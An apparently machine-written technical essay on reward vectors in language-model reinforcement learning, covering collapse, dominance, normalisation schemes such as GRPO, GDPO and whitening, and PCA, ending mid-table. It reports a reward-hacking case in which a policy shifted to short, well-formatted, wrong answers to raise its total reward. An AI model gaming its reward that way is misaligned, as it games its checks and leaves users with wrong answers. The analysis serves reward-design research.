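# Multi-dimensional reward vectors in language model training: collapse onto few dimensions, dominance by one, and stability under perturbation

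## What a reward vector is and three ways it can fail

A reward vector is the list of scores that a language model's response receives during training, one for each named dimension, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety or length. Developers combine the scores into a single number and train the model to raise it. Whether they can control each named quality separately depends on how the scores vary together, how the developers add them up, and whether the scores stay the same when someone rewords the input.

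### From one score to several

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Much of its later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

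Developers traditionally score open-ended writing with a reward model, a separate network that outputs a single score. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to agree with their choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between the two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. Training a policy on such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

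A single reward score leaves out a lot of information about a response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, suspect that a network trained only on "chosen" and "rejected" labels misses finer differences in quality. This leaves room for reward hacking, where the policy settles on a shortcut, such as formulaic or repetitive text, that scores well but isn't good. They argue that such shortcuts are harder to find if a response has to do well on several attributes at once. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, instead want several scores so that a person can interpret them. If 60% of a response's score came from its length and 40% from its helpfulness, a developer could see the bias and remove the length part.

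*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that a reward model with one output gives the policy one dimension of feedback, however many parameters the model has, so training can push in only one direction. This seems right, but it also applies to most multi-score training, because developers usually combine the scores into a single weighted sum before they compute any update. The extra dimensions let developers choose how that sum is made up and record what went into it, but neither is much use if the dimensions are copies of each other.

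### Where the scores come from

Wang and colleagues' reward model, ArmoRM, computes all its scores with one network. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and response together. At the last token, its final layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the whole text. A linear layer turns that list into 19 scores, each a different weighted sum of the same numbers. Wang and colleagues fitted the linear layer by regression to ratings from eight datasets and left the language model unchanged.

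ArmoRM's 19 objectives include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from one dataset; truthfulness, honesty and a second helpfulness score from another; a safe-or-unsafe label; and five scores for computer code. Wang and colleagues noticed that some objectives were very similar but kept them separate because different judges had produced them under different instructions. Because of this overlap, we should not expect ArmoRM to provide 19 independent signals.

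A small gating network then sets the weights. Its only input is the prompt's representation, and it outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the weights differ from prompt to prompt. This is meant to make safety count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and much less when it is a request for help with mathematics. Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so any sum with non-negative weights would have favored long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each objective to make its correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback, though this doesn't guarantee zero correlation on other data.

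The ratings behind such models come from people or from other models. GPT-4 supplied the ones in UltraFeedback. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States instead, with at least three of them rating each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and trained a reward model with five outputs on the result. (In those ratings helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, which already hints at the trouble.)

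Rubrics are a newer source. A rubric is a list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, and a language model acting as judge marks the response against each of them. The marking schemes differ a good deal:

- The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4.
- Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, who trained Meituan's LongCat-Flash on a mixture that changes with the task, record a pass or a fail, and a response that fails any essential criterion gets zero for the whole rubric.
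- Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, take the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "No", which gives a continuous measure of confidence.

Simple programs compute the remaining rewards. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for training models that reason over images and text, one rule compares the final answer with the known correct one. Another scores the format, giving 1 point for a valid reasoning block and exactly one boxed answer, 0.5 if the block is valid but the number of boxes is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For length, Bai and colleagues give full marks to any response no longer than the base model's average successful response, and subtract a penalty that grows quadratically with the excess length.

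Developers mix these sources freely. *DEEPRUBRIC* describes training for agents that search for evidence and write reports with citations, and its reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}.$$

Released models also use mixtures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek applied different length penalties to the model's different reasoning modes. It also replaced the old single-output reward model with a language model that judges by rubric for tasks that are hard to verify. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines helpfulness scores from a judge model with a length adjustment and a conciseness bonus that depends on quality.

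### From the vector to a training signal

Aggregation is the step that turns the vector into one number. With scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the usual rule is the weighted sum

$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, r_i(y).$$

The total by itself means little, since 0.7 may be a fine score on a hard prompt and a poor one on an easy prompt. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick. The advantage of response $j$ is

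$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) intuitively describes the method as comparing several answers to a single question.

Suppose four responses to one prompt get these scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

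| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Variance measures how much one dimension differs between responses. Take each score's distance from the dimension's mean, square the distances, and average the squares. The mean of every column here is 3, so the distances for helpfulness are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Covariance does the same for a pair of dimensions, multiplying their distances instead of squaring one. For helpfulness and correctness the products are 2, 2, 1 and 4, with an average of 2.25. A positive covariance means that the two dimensions tend to be high on the same responses. The covariance matrix collects all of these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal:

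| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 |
| Correctness | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Brevity | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Covariances are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the scores. Correlation removes the scale by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so it always lies between −1 and 1. The correlation is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9 between helpfulness and correctness, about −0.32 between helpfulness and brevity, and 0 between correctness and brevity.

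With all three weights equal to 1, the totals are 7, 5, 12 and 12. Their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is 3.08, so the GRPO advantages are −0.65, −1.30, 0.97 and 0.97. C and D get the same advantage, although C is a short, decent answer and D is a long, excellent one.

### The three faults

Dimension collapse means that several named dimensions vary together so closely that the vector contains far fewer independent signals than names. Helpfulness and correctness in the table have mostly collapsed. For a complete case, suppose responses A to D score 1, 1, 0, 0 on both helpfulness and correctness, and 1, 0, 1, 0 on both safety and politeness. The vector then has four dimensions but only two independent signals. Yet with equal weights neither signal dominates, because each pair of dimensions supplies half of the variance in the total. The vector is also stable if the scorer returns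 the same numbers after a harmless rewording.

Dominance means that one dimension, or one direction shared by several, determines most of the aggregated training signal. It can occur even when the dimensions are uncorrelated. The weights in *M3OPD-Reasoner* are 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format. If both were pass-or-fail checks, and four responses covered every combination of pass and fail, the scores would be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each dimension would contribute its variance times the square of its weight, a ratio of 0.81 to 0.01, so accuracy would account for almost 99% of the variance in the total. The two dimensions remain distinct, and both can be stable. Few people would call this case a fault, since the developers presumably meant accuracy to come first. Dominance becomes a fault when the weights suggest a different balance from the one that results.

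Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a case of the harmful kind in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with equal weights for accuracy, format and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so format and length together must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. None of the three checks was faulty. The policy had shifted toward short, well-formatted, wrong answers, and once those filled the groups, there were few correct responses left to learn from. This example covers five training steps in one setting, so it shows that equal weights can fail this way but gives little evidence of how often they do.

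Rubric criteria with equal weights can also have unequal influence. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that satisfy it minus the average for responses that don't. A criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain, just as the scale of any reward acts as an extra weight. When they equalised the gains using the true labels, the share of response groups in perfectly correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Uneven influence is worth measuring, but removing it doesn't necessarily improve results.

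Another common remedy for dominance is a gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends multiplying the format reward into the correctness reward instead of adding it, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for good formatting. In the earlier example, the four responses scored 1, 1, 0, 0 on correctness and 1, 0, 1, 0 on format. If format counts only when the answer is correct, the format scores become 1, 0, 0, 0, and their correlation with correctness rises from 0 to 0.58. The gate therefore reduces dominance but moves the vector somewhat closer to collapse. That may well be a good trade, but the developer should know about it.

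Perturbation instability means that the scores, or the relations between dimensions, change under a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase of the prompt. Suppose four responses, A to D, score 1, 1, 0, 0 on helpfulness and 1, 0, 1, 0 on safety, and the two dimensions have equal weights. There is no collapse or dominance, and A is the best response. If paraphrasing the prompt changes the safety scores to 0, 1, 0, 1, the best response becomes B, even though the variances, the zero correlation and therefore the covariance matrix stay the same.

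The relations can also shift. Had the safety scores come out as 1, 1, 0, 0 after the rewording, their correlation with helpfulness would have jumped from 0 to 1, and a vector with two signals under one wording would have had one under another. A correlation table from the original prompts gives no warning of either problem. (Correlations also drift in the ordinary course of training. Bai and colleagues keep re-estimating the covariance matrix because it moves as the policy changes. That is a different matter, since the responses themselves are then different.)

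### Other things that papers call "collapse"

The word has several meanings in this literature, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

Advantage collapse happens when aggregation gives different reward vectors the same training signal, even if the vectors themselves are sound. Responses C and D above are an example. Yuan and colleagues call the loss of information in the sum "reward-profile collapse". With equal weights, the vectors [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] have the same total, though one may represent a correct answer in the wrong format and the other a wrong answer in the right format.

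Dividing by the standard deviation loses more information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest example, with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Each response's total is 0, 1 or 2, which gives six possible unordered pairs. GRPO reduces these to two outcomes, in which the advantages are either both zero or −0.71 and 0.71. (These values use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of responses; dividing by the number itself gives −1 and 1.) When the other response fails both checks, a response that passes both gets no more credit than one that passes only one. Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding, and in this example it gives a double pass twice the advantage of a single pass. GRPO's loss happens after the rewards are assigned, so it can occur even when both dimensions of the vector are good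 and entirely independent.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use "advantage collapse" for a different problem, in which every response in a group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This affected 28 to 45% of training batches in their mathematics experiments. It can happen with a single reward, so it is not evidence about how reward vectors behave.

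*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses "collapse" to mean a training run that breaks down, with the policy getting rapidly worse and its reward dropping. The cause can be a badly designed reward, poor settings, or small numerical differences between the software that generates the responses and the software that trains on them. In a single paper, Liu and colleagues use the word both for reward combinations that collapse into identical advantages and for a GRPO run whose correctness score starts to fall after about 400 steps, which they call a partial training collapse.

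### What depends on the dimensions being separate

Suppose that a reward model's safety score is in practice a copy of its helpfulness score $h$. The developer has set a weight $w_h$ for helpfulness and $w_s$ for safety, and the two terms in the sum come to

$$w_h h + w_s h = (w_h + w_s)\,h.$$

Only the sum of the weights matters, so moving weight from helpfulness to safety changes nothing. If helpfulness and safety are the only two dimensions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the sum too, and no choice of positive weights affects training.

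On many prompts this would do no harm, because the best response is both helpful and safe. It would do harm when someone asks for something dangerous, because the most compliant response is then also the least safe. A developer who noticed the problem and raised the safety weight would reward compliance even more. A gating network like ArmoRM's, which is meant to shift weight to safety on these prompts, would have the same effect automatically.

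An audit that relies on the dimensions' labels fails in a similar way. If the helpfulness and safety dimensions have collapsed into one, an improvement in helpfulness alone could have raised the average safety score over a training run. A high correlation between the two scores doesn't prove that they have collapsed, because weak responses are often bad at everything, so even accurate scores can move together on ordinary responses. To test for collapse, an auditor has to check whether the scores diverge on responses that are helpful but unsafe, and on others that are safe but useless.

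## What the algebra says about adding correlated rewards

How much each dimension counts in a weighted reward sum depends on its weight, how widely its score varies, and how strongly that score correlates with the others. All three appear in the formula for the variance of a sum, so a developer can calculate their effects from a sample of scored responses before training.

### Scale acts as a second weight

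To compare dimensions that use different units, we can standardise them. The standardised score is $z_k = (r_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the mean and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation, and it always has mean 0 and variance 1. Writing the raw rewards in terms of the standardised ones gives

$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k w_k \mu_k + \sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_k.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. In the second term, the effective weight on each standardised reward is $w_k \sigma_k$. A developer who sets every $w_k$ to 1 therefore weights each standardised reward by the standard deviation of the original reward.

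Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.4 and equal weights. Their variances are 2.25 and 0.16, which add up to 2.41, so the first reward supplies 93% of the variance in the total. For an even split, the second reward would need 3.75 times the weight of the first.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a more general version. In a very large group, the correlation between reward $i$ and the GRPO advantage is

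$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. For the two rewards above this comes to 0.97 and 0.26. Their remedy is the same as the first step of GDPO: standardise each reward within the group, then add. With this method, nobody changes the ranking of the responses by converting one score from a 0–4 scale to a 0–100 scale. With GRPO, that conversion can change the ranking.

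Bai and colleagues, whose training method is called RDPO, propose a number for judging any way of adding rewards. Their "effective information efficiency" is the product of a projection term and a correlation term:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta_{\text{proj}} \times \eta_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \eta_{\text{proj}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{n \sum_k w_k^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{corr}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{j,k} |\rho_{jk}|}.$$

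Here $n$ is the number of rewards, $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$, and the $w_k$ are the weights on the standardised rewards. In the example the weights are 1.5 and 0.4, so the projection term is $1.9^2/(2 \times 2.41) = 0.75$. The rewards are independent, so the correlation term is 1 and the efficiency is also 0.75.

A projection term of 0.75 is halfway to the worst case, because with two rewards and positive weights the term can't fall below 0.5. Equal weights also count as ideal under this term, so the deliberately uneven weights in *M3OPD-Reasoner* would get only 0.61 if both checks had the same variance.

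The correlation term has a different problem, which is that it ignores the sign of the correlation. For two rewards it equals $1/(1+|\rho|)$, so correlations of −0.8 and 0.8 both give 0.56. Bai and colleagues justify this by pointing out that rewards which move in opposite directions cancel each other's useful variation when added, which is true of the sum. But a positive correlation means that the sum counts the shared part twice, whereas a negative one may reflect a real conflict. Helpfulness and safety scores should move in opposite directions on dangerous requests, so a low efficiency there is no reason to distrust the vector.

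### What separate normalisation gains and what it costs

Standardising each reward before adding them also reduces advantage collapse. The table gives GDPO's example in full, with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. It uses the standard deviation that divides by the number of responses.

| Scores of response 1 | Scores of response 2 | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalisation |
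|---|---|---|---|
| any | the same | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |

The other cases follow by swapping the responses or the rewards. GRPO produces two distinct groups of advantages, while normalising each reward separately produces three, because a response that scores higher on both rewards receives an advantage from each.

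Separate normalisation doesn't help with the second row, where a correct answer in the wrong format still ties with a wrong answer in the right format. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method recovers such differences in a group of three responses where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. This seems to be a mistake, at least with equal weights. The normalised rewards are non-zero but exact negatives of each other, so they add up to zero for all three responses. More generally, if every reward has the same standard deviation within a group, separate normalisation with equal weights ranks the responses exactly as GRPO does and changes only the size of the advantages.

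The same loss occurs with continuous scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO gives a caption the same advantage for every set of scores with the same sum, as long as the competing captions stay fixed. A caption that scores 0.9 for precision and 0.4 for recall therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.4 and 0.9. Normalising each reward separately breaks these ties but creates others, because any smooth rule that combines several scores into one number must give some different sets of scores the same result.

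A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the two-response case this also gives three groups, but Liu and colleagues calculate that it adds only a few distinct advantages with more responses or more rewards. I would not rely much on these counts.

 A count of distinct advantages doesn't tell a developer whether the extra distinctions are ones worth training on.

The drawback of separate normalisation comes from dividing by a standard deviation that changes from prompt to prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean leaves the training objective unchanged up to a constant, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to several rewards in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. If we hold the normalising statistics fixed, GDPO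 gives reward $k$ a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ on prompt $x$, so a reward that barely varies on a prompt gets a very large weight there.

Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0, 0 on correctness and 0.70, 0.71, 0.70, 0.71 on length, with equal weights. GRPO's advantages are about 0.99, 1.01, −1.01 and −0.99, so length hardly matters. If each reward is normalised separately, its scores become 1s and −1s, and the advantages are 0, 2, −2 and 0. The first response, which is correct, now ties with the fourth, which is wrong, because their length scores differ by 0.01.

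Some of that difference may also be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as a true value plus random error and points out that, after normalisation, every prompt contributes the same variance to the update. If true differences have a variance of 0.01 on some prompt and the error has a variance of 0.09, 90% of the variance from that prompt is error, yet the prompt counts as much as any other. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in the estimated update. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes it a hundred times higher, other things being equal. Both analyses concern a single reward, but separate normalisation also divides each reward by its own standard deviation.

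Pass-or-fail rewards are less affected. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that, with four responses, such a reward has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four score the same. The range widens in larger groups. With 16 responses, the same formula gives 0.25 when one response passes and 0.52 when half do, so a rare pass gets about twice the weight.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, respond by multiplying each weight by the reward's standard deviation in the group and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.4, equal weights become 0.79 and 0.21. But $\sigma_k$ times the standardised reward is just the raw reward minus its mean, so the two operations cancel:

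$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_k - \mu_k)}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}.$$

DVAO's numerator is the same as GRPO's, so it ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as GRPO does, but its advantages are smaller unless the rewards are perfectly correlated. Jiang and colleagues see high variance as a sign of a strong learning signal, whereas Ichihara and colleagues see the extra influence of high-variance rewards as a problem to fix. Either can be right, since a score may vary a lot because the responses really differ or because someone chose a wide scale.

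### Correlation changes the weights again

Now suppose that every reward is standardised, so that scale no longer matters. Let $\Sigma$ be the correlation matrix and $w$ the list of weights. The covariance of the weighted sum with reward $k$ is

$$(\Sigma w)_k = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \rho_{jk}.$$

When rewards have unit variance, each reward's covariance with the weighted sum is its own weight plus every other reward's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two. For two rewards with weights $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, the covariances are $a + \rho b$ and $b + \rho a$. If the weights are 1.0 and 0.3 and the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariances are also 1.0 and 0.3, as the developer would expect. At a correlation of 0.98 they are 1.29 and 1.28, so the sum follows both rewards almost equally.

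People who build composite indices have long known about this. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured each variable's importance with Pearson's correlation ratio, which is the share of the index's variance that the variable accounts for on its own. In many cases this was very different from the importance the developers had declared, and often no set of non-negative weights could produce the declared importance.

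This follows from the two-reward formula. If $a$ is at least as large as $b$ and both are non-negative, the second covariance divided by the first is at least $\rho$, and it equals $\rho$ when $b = 0$. If the correlation is 0.98 and a developer removes the second reward from the sum, the sum's covariance with that reward is still 98% of its covariance with the first. Only a negative weight would make the ratio smaller.

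*Purely analytic composites* (2026), a psychometrics paper, observes that even standardised, equally weighted variables contribute unequal shares of the total's variance when they are correlated. This qualifies Ichihara and colleagues' claim that their method makes all rewards contribute evenly. In their theorem, each of $K$ rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage if the rewards are uncorrelated; otherwise, the correlation also depends on the rewards' covariances. In the earlier table of four responses, where helpfulness and correctness are nearly duplicates, the equally weighted total of the standardised scores correlates 0.78 with helpfulness, 0.93 with correctness and 0.33 with brevity. An even split would give 0.68 for each.

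Olaleye and colleagues describe the same effect in another way. They construct new scores, $z = \Sigma^{-1/2} A$, from the standardised rewards $A$. These decorrelated components have unit variance and no correlation with each other. In terms of the components, the ordinary weighted sum is

$$w^\top A = (\Sigma^{1/2} w)^\top z,$$

so the effective weights are $\Sigma^{1/2} w$. Take weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The matrix $\Sigma^{1/2}$ then has 0.894 on the diagonal and 0.447 off it, which gives effective weights of 1.12 and 0.89. The developer asked for a ratio of 2 to 1 and got 1.25 to 1.

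There are many ways to decorrelate a set of scores, and the choice affects both the effective weights and what counts as, for example, the "decorrelated component of safety". The symmetric square root used here, known as ZCA, maximises the sum of the correlations between each component and its own reward. Another method, based on the Cholesky decomposition, gives components that depend on the order of the rewards.

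High correlations often come from the reward design. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the model earned nothing for format, length or structure unless its accuracy score was positive. For a pass-or-fail reward gated in this way on a pass-or-fail accuracy check, the correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{fmt}}(1 - p_{\text{acc}})}{p_{\text{acc}}(1 - p_{\text{fmt}})}},$$

where $p_{\text{acc}}$ is the share of correct responses and $p_{\text{fmt}}$ the share that are both correct and well formatted. With shares of 0.5 and 0.25, this gives the 0.58 from the earlier example of a gate. Once nearly every correct response is well formatted, the two shares are almost equal and the correlation approaches 1. The gate thus makes the rewards more redundant as the model gets better at formatting.

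Across whole batches in these experiments, the covariance terms made up 34% of the variance of the unwhitened sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. These figures don't carry over directly to GDPO, which depends on how rewards correlate among responses to the same prompt.

### Adjusting the size of the update

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the weighted sum alone and change what GRPO divides it by. GRPO's denominator is the standard deviation of the total, which is the square root of the sum of all the covariances. They replace the covariances with correlations:

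$$A_{\text{CorrGRPO}} = \frac{\sum_l (R_l - \bar{R}_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m} \rho_{lm}} + \varepsilon}.$$

The $R_l$ already include the developer's weights, $\bar{R}_l$ is the group mean, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If someone enters the same reward twice, the numerator doubles. All four correlations are 1, so the denominator is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the advantage is $R - \bar{R}$, the same as for a single copy.

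This remedy is limited. GRPO passes the same test, because doubling a reward also doubles its standard deviation, and the protection disappears when there is a third reward. Suppose helpfulness appears twice and an uncorrelated safety reward once. The numerator then gives helpfulness twice the weight of safety, and dividing by the denominator, $\sqrt{5}$, doesn't change that ratio.

Hu and colleagues state that their method, CorrGRPO, preserves the relative weights of the rewards and, within a prompt, changes only the size of the update. Prompts can still gain or lose influence relative to one another. Their motivating example has three rewards. The first two correlate at 0.98, and the third reward's variance supplies 91.1% of the covariance sum. CorrGRPO stops the third reward from controlling the denominator, but that reward still dominates the numerator and therefore the ranking of the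 responses.

### Whitening and sign reversal

Whitening replaces the standardised rewards with their decorrelated components before adding, so the chosen weights $w$ apply to the components. This changes the relative weights on the standardised rewards, which become $v = \Sigma^{-1/2} w$ and can be negative.

Two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$ show how this happens. We can split the weights into a common part, $(a+b)/2$, which both rewards receive, and a difference, $(a-b)/2$, which we add for the heavier reward and subtract for the lighter one. When the correlation $\rho$ is high, the sum of the two rewards varies a lot and their difference varies little. Whitening evens this out by dividing the common part by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and the difference by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

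$$s = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}.$$

The heavier reward's whitened weight is $v_1 = s + d$. The lighter one's is $v_2 = s - d$, which is negative when $d$ is larger than $s$. Squaring both and rearranging gives the condition

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.6/1.09 = 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the common part is 0.65/1.407 = 0.46 and the difference is 0.35/0.141 = 2.47, so the whitened weights are 2.94 and −2.01. If the heavier reward is accuracy and the lighter one is format, a correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than a correct answer in the right format. Training then discourages the right format even though the developer gave it a positive weight. Olaleye and colleagues observed this in a mathematics experiment.

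The threshold correlation depends only on the ratio of the weights, and is 0.8 for a ratio of 2 to 1 and 0.22 for 9 to 1. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so whitening them would reverse the lighter one if its weight were less than about 70% of the other's. As the correlation approaches 1, the two whitened weights become equal and opposite, so the policy learns from the difference between the two scores. The same happens to a pair of near-duplicates with unequal weights in a longer list of rewards.

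This is most worrying if the lighter reward is safety. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer prevents its weight on the raw score from going negative. Their experiments didn't include safety rewards, but the same algebra applies to them.

Two rewards with equal weights never reverse, because the difference between their weights is zero. Whitening divides both weights by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so their relative weights don't change. RDPO whitens with equal weights, and three of its four task types use only two rewards, such as mathematics with length. If the two normalised scores have the same variance, which RDPO's normalisation achieves only approximately, whitening can't change the balance between them, though it can change how much one task counts relative to another.

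When three rewards are given equal weights, their effective weights can still be far from equal. The table below shows the results of applying each method to the four responses from the earlier example, with every weight set to 1 and the advantages rescaled to unit variance. Response C is short and decent, and response D is long and excellent.

| Method | Weight on standardised helpfulness | Correctness | Brevity | Advantage of C | Advantage of D |
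|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Separate normalisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Whitening | 1.48 | 0.11 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.41 |

Whitening almost eliminates the correctness score, which is largely predictable from the other two. Few developers who gave correctness and brevity the same weight would want this.

### What a weight is supposed to mean

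Whether correlation distorts the weights depends on what the developer meant by them. If the weights apply to the raw rewards, the goal is to maximise $\sum_k w_k J_k$, where $J_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the policy's responses. Correlation then needs no correction, because a response that earns two rewards should get credit for both, even if most responses earn both or neither.

Hu and colleagues' reward for computer code includes 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. These components correlate by construction, since a program can't pass the tests without running. But they work as partial credit, so a program that passes everything should get all 0.95, and the overlap shouldn't be treated as redundancy.

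Correlation does need correcting if each weight applies to the separate component behind a reward. Olaleye and colleagues read the weights this way because, intuitively, a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length is correlated with accuracy. Whitening applies the weights as intended, and a negative weight on the standardised reward follows from that goal. At the average correlations in their three-reward experiment, a weight of 0.3 on length became −0.15 on the standardised length reward. This penalises a response for scoring higher on length than its accuracy and format would predict, which doesn't necessarily make responses shorter.

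Another possible goal is for the sum's covariance with each standardised reward to equal that reward's chosen weight. This requires weights of $\Sigma^{-1} w$, as in a regression. For chosen weights of 1.0 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the required weights are 17.8 and −17.2. The second required weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.3.

The raw-reward reading seems the better default because it gives each weight a fixed meaning, whereas the decorrelated components change whenever the correlations do, including during training. Correction is most justified when two scorers measure the same thing by accident, as when a safety score mostly measures helpfulness. Even then, it's safer to merge the two scores or replace one of them than to whiten them and risk a reversal. A developer can't tell from the correlation matrix alone whether the overlap is accidental.

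## How principal-component and manifold analyses count dimensions

A vector of ten rewards has 45 pairwise correlations, too many to show easily how many independent signals it contains. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the uncorrelated directions along which the scores vary most, and several formulas turn its output into a single count. These formulas can give quite different counts for the same scores, and how an analyst prepares the scores matters just as much.

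### From a table of scores to components

PCA starts with a table that has one row per response and one column per named dimension. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), a paper on performance evaluation that has nothing to do with AI, follows the standard procedure:

1. Subtract each column's mean.
2. Divide each column by its standard deviation. (Analysts skip this step when differences in scale matter.)
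3. Calculate the covariance of every pair of columns. After step 2, these covariances are correlations.
4. Find the vectors $v_k$ and numbers $\lambda_k$ that satisfy $R v_k = \lambda_k v_k$, where $R$ is the matrix from step 3.

Each $v_k$ is a component. Its entries, the loadings, are weights that combine the columns into a new score, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of that score. The first component has the largest variance of any combination whose squared loadings sum to 1. Each later component has the largest variance of any such combination that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix sum to the number of dimensions, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the share of variance that its component explains.

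For the four responses in the earlier example, the correlation matrix gives these components:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Helpfulness | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 65% | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.23 |
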